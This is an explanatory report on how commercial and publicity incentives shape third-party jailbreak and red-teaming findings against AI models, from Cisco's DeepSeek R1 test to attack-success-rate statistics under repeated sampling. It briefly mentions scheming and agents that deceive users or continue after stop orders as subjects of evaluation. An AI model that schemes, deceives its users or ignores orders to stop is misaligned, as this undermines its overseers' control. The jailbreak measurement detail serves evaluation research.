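# Publicity and commercial incentives that push unaffiliated AI testers toward alarming findings

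## What is being compared when outsiders' findings are set against pre-release reports?

Developers of large AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, let a few outside organisations test a new model before they release it. After release, anyone with an account can test it. Both groups look for answers that would help a criminal, safeguards that fail under pressure, and actions that nobody asked for. Their verdicts sometimes differ widely. Microsoft's in-house attack team rated GPT-5 among the safest models OpenAI had made, but within five days of its release in August 2025 a company that sells AI security testing called the model's performance "terrible", according to CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025).

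When outsiders report more alarming findings than pre-release testers did, readers may suspect the earlier testers of being lenient toward a company whose goodwill they need. The later testers have interests too. Security companies sell protection, campaigning groups want attention for a cause, and news media choose stories that people will read. How much the gap reveals depends on what each side tested, which version of the model it used, and what it stood to gain.

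### Who tests, and what they can reach

An access-dependent tester evaluates a model before release with the developer's permission, and may want that permission again. METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, often work this way, as do government institutes in the United States and Britain. They can see things no customer sees. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during development), versions with fewer safeguards and, for some testers, the model's written reasoning. In return, testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI checks what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving it. OpenAI offers to pay them, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result.

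A few outside testers have recently gained more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access to the company. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged the terms weaker than its chief executive had promised. The terms allow OpenAI to ask Apollo Research to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Most pre-release testing has involved less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside organisations rarely got access more than a few weeks before launch. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days instead of weeks, often on a single connection that they share with other testers and that limits how much they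 can send.

An unaffiliated tester has no access arrangement or contract with the developer and uses what any customer can buy, either the public chatbot or the paid connection (API) through which programmers send text to the model. Such testers cannot examine versions stripped of their safeguards or question the developer's staff, but they have unlimited time, test the product that people use, and do not have the developer reading their drafts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) observes that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats, so even these testers are not wholly free of the developer.

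### Jailbreak rates and misbehaving agents

Much of the argument concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. To measure a model's vulnerability to them, a tester starts with a list of harmful goals, runs attacks on each, and passes the model's answers to a judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a successful attack. The attack success rate is the share of goals for which the judge decides that an attack worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading because the rate counts goals rather than single attacks, so the rule for counting a goal as met can change the figure. The model's settings also matter, including the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's conversation. A tester may leave it blank, even though a bank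 building an assistant on the model would write one.

Some jailbreak reports give no success rate. They offer an existence proof, which is a single verified example showing that a behaviour can occur. Such an example does not contradict a low rate in a pre-release report. If a developer found that attacks succeeded for 2 per cent of goals and an outsider then demonstrates one success, both findings can be right.

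The developer publishes its own figures in the system card, a report on the model's tests and risks that usually comes out at release. OpenAI also summarizes outside testers' findings there. Someone who reads only the system card sees the developer's account of those findings, so any mild wording may be the developer's rather than the testers'.

The other kind of finding concerns agents, which are models that run programs, browse the web or send messages in pursuit of a task. These reports usually describe an episode, such as an agent deceiving its user or carrying on after an order to stop. Researchers use the term "scheming" for AI systems "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", a definition quoted in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). Two such reports are harder to compare than two rates. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that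 the software and tools around the model affect what an agent does. Each report also depends on how someone describes the agent's conduct.

### From "outsiders found worse" to "insiders softened"

A suspicious reader argues that the wish to be invited back must have restrained testers who depend on the developer for access, because unaffiliated testers, who have no invitation to lose, found worse problems.

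The claim about motive has good support. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes the point with a parable about an evaluator who fears that he will lose both a job offer and his next evaluation if his report is anything short of glowing. He argues that the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, cannot deal with the influence of future access on present findings. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, add that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees. These sources establish that evaluators face pressure,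 but they do not measure how much it affected any given report.

The last step is the weak one because it assumes that the outsiders' result is the true value and that the insiders are at fault for the whole difference. Those assumptions hold only if the outsiders had no bias of their own and both groups tested the same thing.

### Four parts of one gap

Four things can widen or narrow the gap between two published numbers. One is softening, which means reporting a model's faults as milder than the tester's own evidence shows, or leaving them out. Another is upward bias, a tendency of published findings to look more alarming than the model warrants because of the choice of test, wording or selection. The testers may also have measured different things or tested different versions of the model.

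In an invented example, an access-dependent tester publishes an attack success rate of 20 per cent, and an unaffiliated tester later publishes 50 per cent. Someone who could see everything behind both figures would divide the 30-point gap into four parts. A fair reading of the first tester's evidence gives 25 per cent, so softening accounts for 5 points. That tester had an early version with weaker safeguards, and the same test on the released model would have given 20 per cent, so the version difference narrowed the gap by 5 points. A tester indifferent to the outcome would have got 40 per cent with the second tester's harder attacks, so the difference in measurement accounts for 20 points. The second tester also chose, from several plausible judges, the one that counted the most successes, which added 10 points of upward bias. The sum is 5 − 5 + 20 + 10 = 30.

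Other mixtures give the same 30 points:

| Invented case | Softening | Upward bias | Different measurement | Different version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 5 | 10 | 20 | −5 | 30 |
| Mostly softening | 25 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Mostly upward bias | 0 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| No bias on either side | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

A reader who knows only the 20 and the 50 can calculate the gap but not how much each of the four factors contributed to it. A gap of zero doesn't rule out softening either, because ten points of softening in the pre-release report would be hidden if the developer strengthened the safeguards by ten points before launch.

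Differences in measurement alone can produce large gaps between findings. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025) describes how the security-testing company ran harmful requests against GPT-5.2 on the day OpenAI released it. The requests succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time when sent plainly and 78.5 per cent with the company's strongest attack method. The latter figure fell to 61.8 per cent when the testers switched on a low level of reasoning before each answer. The tester, model and day were the same for all three figures. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* warns that choices in measurement can shift the rate by 50 percentage points or more, even with an identical attack. A tester with three days and capped access may also find less than one with three months, even if neither tones down its findings.

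The size of the version effect is harder to guess. OpenAI stated in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently outsiders often tested the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Where that happened, the version effect should be small on launch day and may grow as the developer updates the product. Where testers worked on a copy with its safeguards removed, their results ought to look worse than the public model's, contrary to the usual account. Kalkar and colleagues propose that each finding apply only to the version and conditions tested, with a new assessment after an update.

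Some cases are hard to assign to one column. A hard attack is a fair test, because real attackers do not choose easy ones. It creates upward bias when the tester picks it for its likely result and then presents the number as a measure of something else, such as how the model behaves in ordinary use. Softening can also be hard to identify. In the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI describes how staff examined the model's failures on an image test about self-harm, found that the automated judge had flagged some answers wrongly, and concluded that the model met its launch requirements. If the staff were right, they corrected an error. A sceptic could call it softening, and only an examination of the answers would show which it was.

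### Affiliation as a matter of degree

The two groups also overlap. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists twelve METR model evaluations as partnerships with developers and three, all of Chinese models, as having no company involvement. So METR depended on the developer for access when it tested GPT-5 but was unaffiliated when it tested DeepSeek-R1. It takes no payment for this work, though it accepts access and tokens (free use of the models) from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

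Commercial firms can have incentives both to report alarming findings and to avoid them. Gray Swan, an AI security company, advertises that 11 recent system cards cite it, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and it counts frontier developers among its customers (Link, 2026, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*). It also sells businesses a product that blocks dangerous behaviour by AI models as they run. Frightening results help sell that product, but results that embarrass a developer could strain relations with it. A firm in this position may test for one developer under contract, sell protection against another's model, and hope to win both as clients. Calling the firm "independent" doesn't establish which way its findings would lean, if they lean at all.

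Ties can also change over time. Promptfoo published its 78.5 per cent figure in December 2025, and three months later OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company. There is no sign in the announcement that the prospect of a sale affected the test. The direction of any effect is also unclear, since a tester can try to attract a buyer by being lenient or by showing how well its tools break things.

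Evaluators and developers have both proposed conditions for independence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that developers should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, that the two should have no other significant business with each other, and that no reward should depend on the findings. Anthropic adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. These conditions address ties to the developer being tested, which would lead evaluators to soften their findings. A firm that sells protection against the same model may have none of these ties and still have a stake in the result.

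### Three routes to upward bias

A stake in the result can affect which tests people choose, how they word a finding, or whether they publish it, even when they are honest.

A tester who builds an evaluation around the attack its engineers know best will probably choose one that works. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, which introduced a standard jailbreak test, argues that inventors substantially exaggerate how well their jailbreaks work, perhaps more often than not. It attributes this to the lack of a good common benchmark, which left researchers to choose their own forbidden requests and their own way of scoring the answers. Researchers with that much freedom who also want a high score can reach one through a series of choices that each seem reasonable.

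Strong wording would not add to the 30 points in the invented case above, though it might determine what a newspaper prints. If an agent copies a file it was told to leave alone, one report may call this a failure to follow instructions and another an attempt to escape. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on scheming with earlier efforts to show that apes can learn language, which it says failed because of researcher bias, a lack of rigour and vagueness about what would count as evidence. It recommends relying less on anecdotes, adding control conditions and avoiding unwarranted mentalistic language, meaning words that credit a machine with beliefs and intentions.

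When only striking results are published or noticed, the public gets a distorted picture, which is called a selection effect. Suppose five unaffiliated testers examine one model with sound methods and get success rates of 20, 30, 35, 40 and 50 per cent. The average is 35 per cent. If only the tester who got 50 thinks the result is worth a blog post, the public sees 50 per cent. Every tester was honest, and a reader who checked the published report line by line would find no mistake, because the distortion comes from the four unpublished results.

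A finding can be true even if the tester had a motive to publish it. Promptfoo had something to gain if GPT-5.2 did badly, and its post ends by urging readers to run their own tests and showing them how to do so with its tool. But Promptfoo could also point to OpenAI's system card, in which GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878 on a standard jailbreak test where its predecessor had scored 0.976. OpenAI's own figures therefore show that resistance to jailbreaks had weakened, although they do not confirm the 78.5 per cent, which came from different attacks and a different judge.

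## What do security companies gain from reporting a high jailbreak rate?

Many AI security companies end a test report as Promptfoo did, by inviting readers to try their tools. Most of their customers are businesses that build chatbots and agents on someone else's model. The vendors offer testing, in which they attack a customer's application and list its weak points, and guardrails, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

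A high jailbreak rate helps a security company sell both protection and testing. It suggests that the model's built-in safeguards will not protect the customer and that the company knows how to find weaknesses. A low rate is much less useful to the company, since a potential customer could conclude that the model needs no extra protection or that the company's attacks are weak.

### From a launch to a sales offer

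Security vendors start with models already in the news. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told Information Security Buzz in August 2025 that vendors "pressure test each major release, verifying their value proposition", which means checking that customers still have a reason to buy. Ford meant this as praise, adding that the tests hold developers to account and that companies using a model need to know how it will handle untrusted input.

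Reporting a jailbreak quickly helps a security company get publicity, because a launch is news for only a few days. NeuralTrust, an AI security start-up, had made its own attack method public in June 2025. xAI released Grok-4 on 9 July, and two days later NeuralTrust got past its safeguards by combining that method with one from Microsoft. The trade publication SecurityWeek covered the result in *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* (2025). NeuralTrust's figures were less dramatic than that headline. The combined attack worked 67 per cent of the time when the goal was instructions for a firebomb, 50 per cent for an illegal drug and 30 per cent for toxic substances.

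Security companies can use reports of jailbreaks to promote their products. When Information Security Buzz asked industry figures about two start-ups' jailbreaks of GPT-5, J Stephen Kowski of the security company SlashNext recommended several layers of defence and then remarked, "That's the approach we use in production". Satyam Sinha, who runs the AI security company Acuvity, said that businesses need "layered, context-aware controls and continuous red-teaming" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults). Both may well be right, but they were also describing the kind of thing their companies sell.

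Some vendors publish a standing report on each well-known model. Promptfoo's *DeepSeek R1 (May 28th Update) Security Report* gives an average pass rate of 40.4 per cent across 39 test categories. Promptfoo rated 3 of these categories as critical in severity and 16 as low, and one group of tests concerns a customer's brand. A reader who sees only the average cannot tell how much of the failure involved serious harm.

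None of this requires a false number, since a vendor can simply leave its duller results unpublished.

### What visibility can be worth

Large security companies have been paying high prices for AI security start-ups. *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, a 2025 post by the market research firm Forrester, counts eight purchases in 18 months, totaling more than $2 billion.

| Buyer | Start-up | Price |
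|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | about $500 million (estimate) |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million |
| Check Point | Lakera | about $300 million |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | about $250 million |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million |
| Tenable | Apex Security | about $105 million |

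Companies have continued to buy AI security start-ups. Zscaler, a cloud security company, announced in November 2025 that it had bought SPLX, one of the two start-ups that had reported on GPT-5 three months earlier. The companies did not disclose the terms (CyberScoop, *Zscaler adds more AI to its offerings with Splx acquisition*). In August 2026, Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*) and Fortinet bought Virtue AI (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security*). HiddenLayer, which is still independent, raised $100 million in September (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*).

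In the latest large deal, from November 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode for a reported $495 million. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, puts Fiddler's share of the price at about four-fifths, which leaves roughly $100 million for Dreadnode. Dreadnode simulates attacks on AI agents, using more than 100 tactics.

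Nobody has separated out how much of these sums publicity earned. Forrester explains the purchases by saying that buyers wanted working products, staff with doctorates and early signs of business with Fortune 500 companies, and that none of them wanted to be the only big vendor without an AI security story. A widely read jailbreak report can help a start-up with most of that list, because it shows off the staff and brings the company to customers' notice. But SPLX might have found a buyer without testing GPT-5. The prices show only how much a start-up's owners stand to gain from being taken seriously.

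### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step before answering and that DeepSeek said had cost very little to train. R1 dominated the technology news. On 31 January the Robust Intelligence team and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania published a security test of it.

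Cisco explained the timing of its test in its post. It opened with the week's headlines about DeepSeek and said it ran the test because there had been little discussion of the model's security.

The team drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public list of 400 harmful behaviours that researchers use to compare attacks. For each request, an automated program looked for a prompt that would get R1 to comply. The team set R1 to its most predictable mode, so the same prompt would tend to produce the same answer. Software then sorted refusals from compliance, and people checked the jailbreaks. The program succeeded on all 50 requests, a 100 per cent attack success rate, and the assessment cost less than $50.

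The test was decent in several respects. The researchers picked the requests at random from a list somebody else had written, which stopped them from choosing the ones R1 handled worst. They also ran the test on other companies' models. Cisco described the result more loosely. It wrote that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt", but the 100 per cent rate is a share of goals, not of individual attempts, so it would not show any refusals the program met on the way. Cisco also described success as an "affirmative answer", which is a lower bar than an answer that would help a criminal.

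Cisco's commercial interest is plain in its post. The company described the method as similar to the one in its own product, AI Defense, so the post also demonstrated what customers could buy. The summary ends by stressing the importance of "third-party guardrails", meaning protection from a company other than the model's developer, which Cisco sells through AI Defense.

Fortune (2025) had the story by Sunday 2 February, two days after the post, and repeated Cisco's sentence about "alarming" results.

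### Did R1 stand out?

According to the post's summary, R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models, which demonstrated at least partial resistance". SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists the comparison models as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The preview version of OpenAI's o1 did best in Cisco's test, with a rate of 26 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 36 per cent. The word "starkly" is fair when R1 is compared with those two. But the rate was 86 per cent for GPT-4o and 96 per cent for Llama. Llama therefore resisted 2 of the 50 requests and R1 resisted none, a difference so small that another draw of 50 might have erased it. The claim of "at least partial resistance" is literally true of Llama but misleading.

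Cisco included these figures in a chart in the same post, but the text was slanted. Its discussion of the results names only one comparison model, o1, the one that made R1 look worst. One reader commented under the post that "the graphic clearly shows that Llama and GPT 4o don't fare much better".

Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", but its own comparison gives little support to this. Llama came from one of the richest companies in the world and scored almost as badly, while o1, which is a reasoning model like R1, scored best. The six models differ in dozens of ways, so comparing them cannot show which part of R1's training was responsible. Another commenter offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little effort into safeguards.

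Cisco's data also showed that two of the best-known American models failed on most or nearly all requests. If Cisco had only wanted to sell guardrails, it could have led with that finding, which would have frightened far more of its customers, since many more of them presumably used GPT-4o than R1. But DeepSeek was in the news that week, and a story about it was more likely to spread. The wish for attention seems to have shaped Cisco's wording more than the wish to sell did.

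### The American government's check

Eight months later, the same family of models was evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government and does not sell guardrails. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) covers R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and the later V3.1. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models tested complied with 8 per cent. CAISI regarded R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

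Cisco was right on the main point. R1 and its update were very easy to jailbreak, as two teams found using different requests and attacks.

CAISI had interests too. Its announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI is also the US government's main contact point for AI companies that want to arrange testing. It therefore needs the goodwill of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it used for comparison, but not DeepSeek's. Any bias from the administration or from these company relationships would widen the reported gap between American and Chinese models.

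Two of CAISI's choices could have affected the size of that gap. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, explains that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines rather than through DeepSeek's service. That is a fair test for a business that downloads the model, but it leaves out any filters that DeepSeek applies for users of its own app. CAISI also chose a different comparison group from Cisco's. It used GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4, all released after R1 first appeared, and no model from Meta. CAISI's 8 per cent figure shows that R1-0528 was far behind the American models of mid-2025. It does not support the claim that R1 stood apart from all the leading models of January, because Cisco's own chart shows Llama at 96 per cent.

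CAISI has published favorable safety results for a Chinese model, which is some evidence against a strong national bias in its measurements. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. Publicly available attacks never hijacked the model when it worked as an agent, and it refused most malicious requests about cyberattacks, even under a public jailbreak. CAISI judged it potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. However, GLM-5.2 never refused when the task was to build a working exploit step by step, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did.

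People in China also treated R1's weakness as real. Ticong mentions that Huawei and Zhejiang University built a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. They had their own product to promote, but their national interest was opposed to CAISI's.

### What holds vendors back

A vendor that exaggerates can be caught, because anyone can get access to the same model and run a test. A test can cost less than $50, but outsiders may not know enough about the vendor's method to repeat it. Several readers of Cisco's post asked for enough detail to reproduce the result, and Cisco had put off a full account of its attack program to a later post. Most business customers will never rerun a test, so rival firms and researchers are the main people likely to expose an exaggeration.

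Security companies may also hold back because they want business from developers. A start-up that hopes to win developers as customers, as Gray Swan has, or to sell itself to one, as Promptfoo did, has a reason not to humiliate OpenAI. It has less reason to spare DeepSeek, which an American security company could hardly expect to have as a client. If this incentive matters, reports should be harsher about some developers than others. Cisco's post fits that pattern, since Cisco put R1's failure in the summary and showed those of Llama and GPT-4o only in the chart. But one post is little evidence, and DeepSeek's prominence in the news that week could also explain the emphasis.

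Vendors sometimes state the limits of their own work. One commenter asked Cisco to include a section on limitations next time. In November 2025 the company published *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues), a larger study of eight open-weight models. It opens with a disclaimer that a language model judged the attacks, that the results may include false positives and false negatives, and that repeating the test may not give identical figures. The same paragraph describes the findings as intended to highlight risks "and the value of professional AI security solutions".

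Chang and colleagues seem to have reported the study's numbers carefully on the whole. Single-prompt attacks on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, succeeded 6.35 per cent of the time. OpenAI's own tests had found refusal rates between 96 and 98.2 per cent, or failure rates of roughly 2 to 4 per cent. The researchers called the two sets of results roughly consistent, although a vendor seeking publicity could have claimed up to three times as many failures as OpenAI reported.

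Their summary is a little less careful. It describes attacks spread over a whole conversation as 2 to 10 times as successful as single prompts. Dividing the figures in their table gives 1.7 times for the least affected model, Google's Gemma 3, and 8.5 times for the most affected, Microsoft's Phi-4. The summary rounds both numbers up, which slightly overstates the results but doesn't change the finding that long conversations weaken safeguards.

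In the same table, conversation-long attacks succeeded 80 per cent of the time against DeepSeek V3.1, 86 per cent against Alibaba's Qwen3, 87 per cent against Meta's Llama 3.3 and 93 per cent against Mistral Large-2. V3.1 is a later model than R1, so this is not a retest of the January result. The figures do suggest that weak safeguards were common among open-weight models, not peculiar to DeepSeek.

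### Researchers who compete on attack scores

Academics can also gain from a high rate, even though they have no guardrails to sell. Javier Rando, a researcher in AI security, complained in a post on ICLR Blogposts, a site linked to a leading machine-learning conference, that jailbreak research had become a new ImageNet competition. ImageNet was an image-recognition contest in which teams competed for small improvements in score. Rando described the typical jailbreak paper as one that takes a well-known weakness, varies the attack slightly and reports success rates 5 per cent higher on some model.

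A high jailbreak rate helps a vendor by making the model look weak, and it helps an academic by making a new attack look strong. The academic's incentive helps to explain the exaggerated jailbreak claims that *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* found. Researchers can also raise their scores by choosing poorly defended models. Rando urges them to attack systems that somebody claims are robust, because success against a model that never had serious defences teaches little.

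A few of Rando's colleagues objected that even minor papers train people and build shared knowledge that may lead to breakthroughs. Others thought that deployed systems were becoming harder to break. Rando accepted much of this but attributed most of the improvement to the extra components that companies put around their models, and maintained that every system so far had been broken in some way. Rando also noted that researchers still used an early attack called GCG to measure robustness and mostly ignored its slightly better successors. If so, the contest for higher scores has affected the number of papers more than the standard measurements.

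A single document can serve both commercial and research interests. Cisco wrote its R1 post with university researchers and presented the attack program as an advance on an earlier method from the same team. A score of 100 per cent benefited both Cisco's product and the research.

### What older cybersecurity research found

Security companies published free reports about hackers long before they tested chatbots, and scholars have studied how the wish to sell affected those reports. For *A tale of two cybers* (2020), Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018. Companies wrote 629 of them, and independent research centres wrote the other 71.

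One paper on security companies' threat reports describes them as primarily marketing. Customers find it hard to judge how good a security company is, so the company publishes a detailed account of a dramatic break-in to show its staff's skill. The paper quotes a researcher at the security firm Kaspersky, who described the purpose of such reports as a "PR-coup" that brings in customers and respect from the industry. A typical report describes a threat and points to products that deal with it, as Cisco's R1 post does.

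Maschmeyer and colleagues treat exaggeration within single reports as a well-established problem and focus instead on which threats go unreported. Companies favoured attacks that used an unusual technique or hit a prominent victim, preferably the kind that could afford protection. Activists and charities rarely met these criteria. Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13 per cent) discussed threats to civil society, and only 22 made them the main subject. The independent centres wrote mostly about these threats.

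This comparison is weakened by the fact that the independent centres choose their subjects too, and some exist to protect activists. Ronald Deibert, who co-wrote the study, directs the best known of them, Citizen Lab. The study therefore shows that the two groups picked different threats, but not what the right mix would have been. Its evidence for the commercial motive is that pattern and three case studies in which companies reported selectively on attacks against civil society.

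A security vendor has more control over the findings of a jailbreak report than over those of a hacking report, because it designs the attack, picks the target and decides what counts as success. A company that investigates a break-in has to work with what the hackers did. But outsiders can check jailbreak findings more easily, because they can usually get access to the model, whereas they could seldom inspect a hacked network.

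Figures can also come out too high without anyone intending it, as *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft, shows. To estimate the cost of cybercrime in a country, a survey asks perhaps 1,000 people about their losses, takes the average and multiplies it by the population. If one person falsely reports a loss of $50,000, the average rises by $50, which adds $10 billion to the estimate for 200 million adults. A false answer in the other direction cannot cancel this out, because losses cannot be below zero. In a 2006 survey by the US Federal Trade Commission, two answers that the staff threw out as unreliable would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the estimate. Straight Statistics' *Cybercrime claims* (2011) quotes Florêncio and Herley's conclusion that no faith can be placed in the surveys available at the time.

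An attack success rate cannot grow without limit like this, since it stops at 100 per cent. But Florêncio and Herley also showed that when true cases are rarer than counting errors, the errors make up most of the count, and this does apply to jailbreak tests. Suppose that attacks truly work on 2 per cent of harmful goals, and that the judge wrongly counts 5 per cent of the failures as successes. The tester will report about 6.9 per cent, more than three times the true figure. With a true rate of 50 per cent, the same judge would produce a report of 52.5 per cent. False positives therefore distort the results of well-defended models far more than those of weak ones, and a vendor whose product sells better when the rate is high has little reason to look for them.

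## How can the same model score very differently on jailbreak tests?

Besides the judge, the tester chooses which harmful goals to include, how many, and how often to try each one. Any of these choices can change the attack success rate even if the model stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues traced these effects through well-known academic jailbreak studies and reran some of the experiments. All six work for Microsoft, which sells AI products and would benefit if customers worried less about jailbreaks, but most of their argument is arithmetic that anyone can check.

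### One attempt or several hundred

A chatbot can give different answers to the same request because the software that runs it picks words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A model that refuses on the first try may comply on the tenth. Many testers count a jailbreak goal as met if any attempt works, so they can raise the reported success rate by making more attempts.

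To see how much, let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. In every other case at least one attempt works, so the chance of meeting the goal is

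1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 40 per cent after 50 attempts and 98 per cent after 392.

In a 2023 study, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared their own jailbreak with GCG, an early attack that researchers still use as a standard. They reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG against Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two rates measured different things. For their own method, Huang and colleagues collected 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, they ran 500 steps to improve the prompt but took only one answer at the end. A fairer comparison would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 intermediate prompts had worked. Without that comparison,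 the 58-point gap doesn't show which method is stronger.

Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 answers per request under every setting, the average chance that a single answer succeeded stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success began to rise at much lower temperatures. Raising the temperature made success less likely on many requests, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost none before, and a small chance often produces at least one success in 49 tries.

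Repeating a request can even raise the success rate close to that of a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests that Junjie Chu and colleagues had written to compare 17 jailbreaks, and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 88 per cent for their best jailbreak on that model and less than 60 per cent for most of the others. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different judges. The 83 per cent also depended on a temperature of 2.0, twice the highest that Huang and colleagues had tried.

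*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models at home. The researchers sent 50 plain requests to a Llama 2 model. None succeeded on a single try. After 100 tries each, the strictest of three judges counted a success for half of the requests, and an informal reading of the answers put the share at about 42 per cent.

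The formula exaggerates how fast real rates climb, because it gives every goal the same p. If half the goals have a 2 per cent chance and the other half have none, the average is still 1 per cent, but no number of attempts will push the rate above 50 per cent. Gray Swan's tests of a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, show the difference for prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks got through 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If every goal had the same 4.7 per cent chance, the rate would be 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after a hundred.

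Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) let p vary from goal to goal in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. In their model, the share of goals not yet achieved after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where a small α means that many goals are very hard to achieve. This is a much slower decline than the formula gives, but the success rate still rises with every extra attempt, and it rises faster for some attacks than for others. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

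Nguyen and colleagues reversed a ranking in a similar way. One attack scored 64 per cent and another 32 per cent when the first could use up to 25 answers per goal and the second only one. With five answers each, the first scored 16 per cent and the second 66 per cent. The change also left the first attack with fewer starting points for its search, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

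Feng and colleagues argue that single-attempt tests understate the danger, since a criminal can automate thousands of tries, so a tester who makes hundreds of attempts isn't necessarily exaggerating. A rate is misleading when it is published without the number of attempts, or compared with a rate that someone else measured with fewer.

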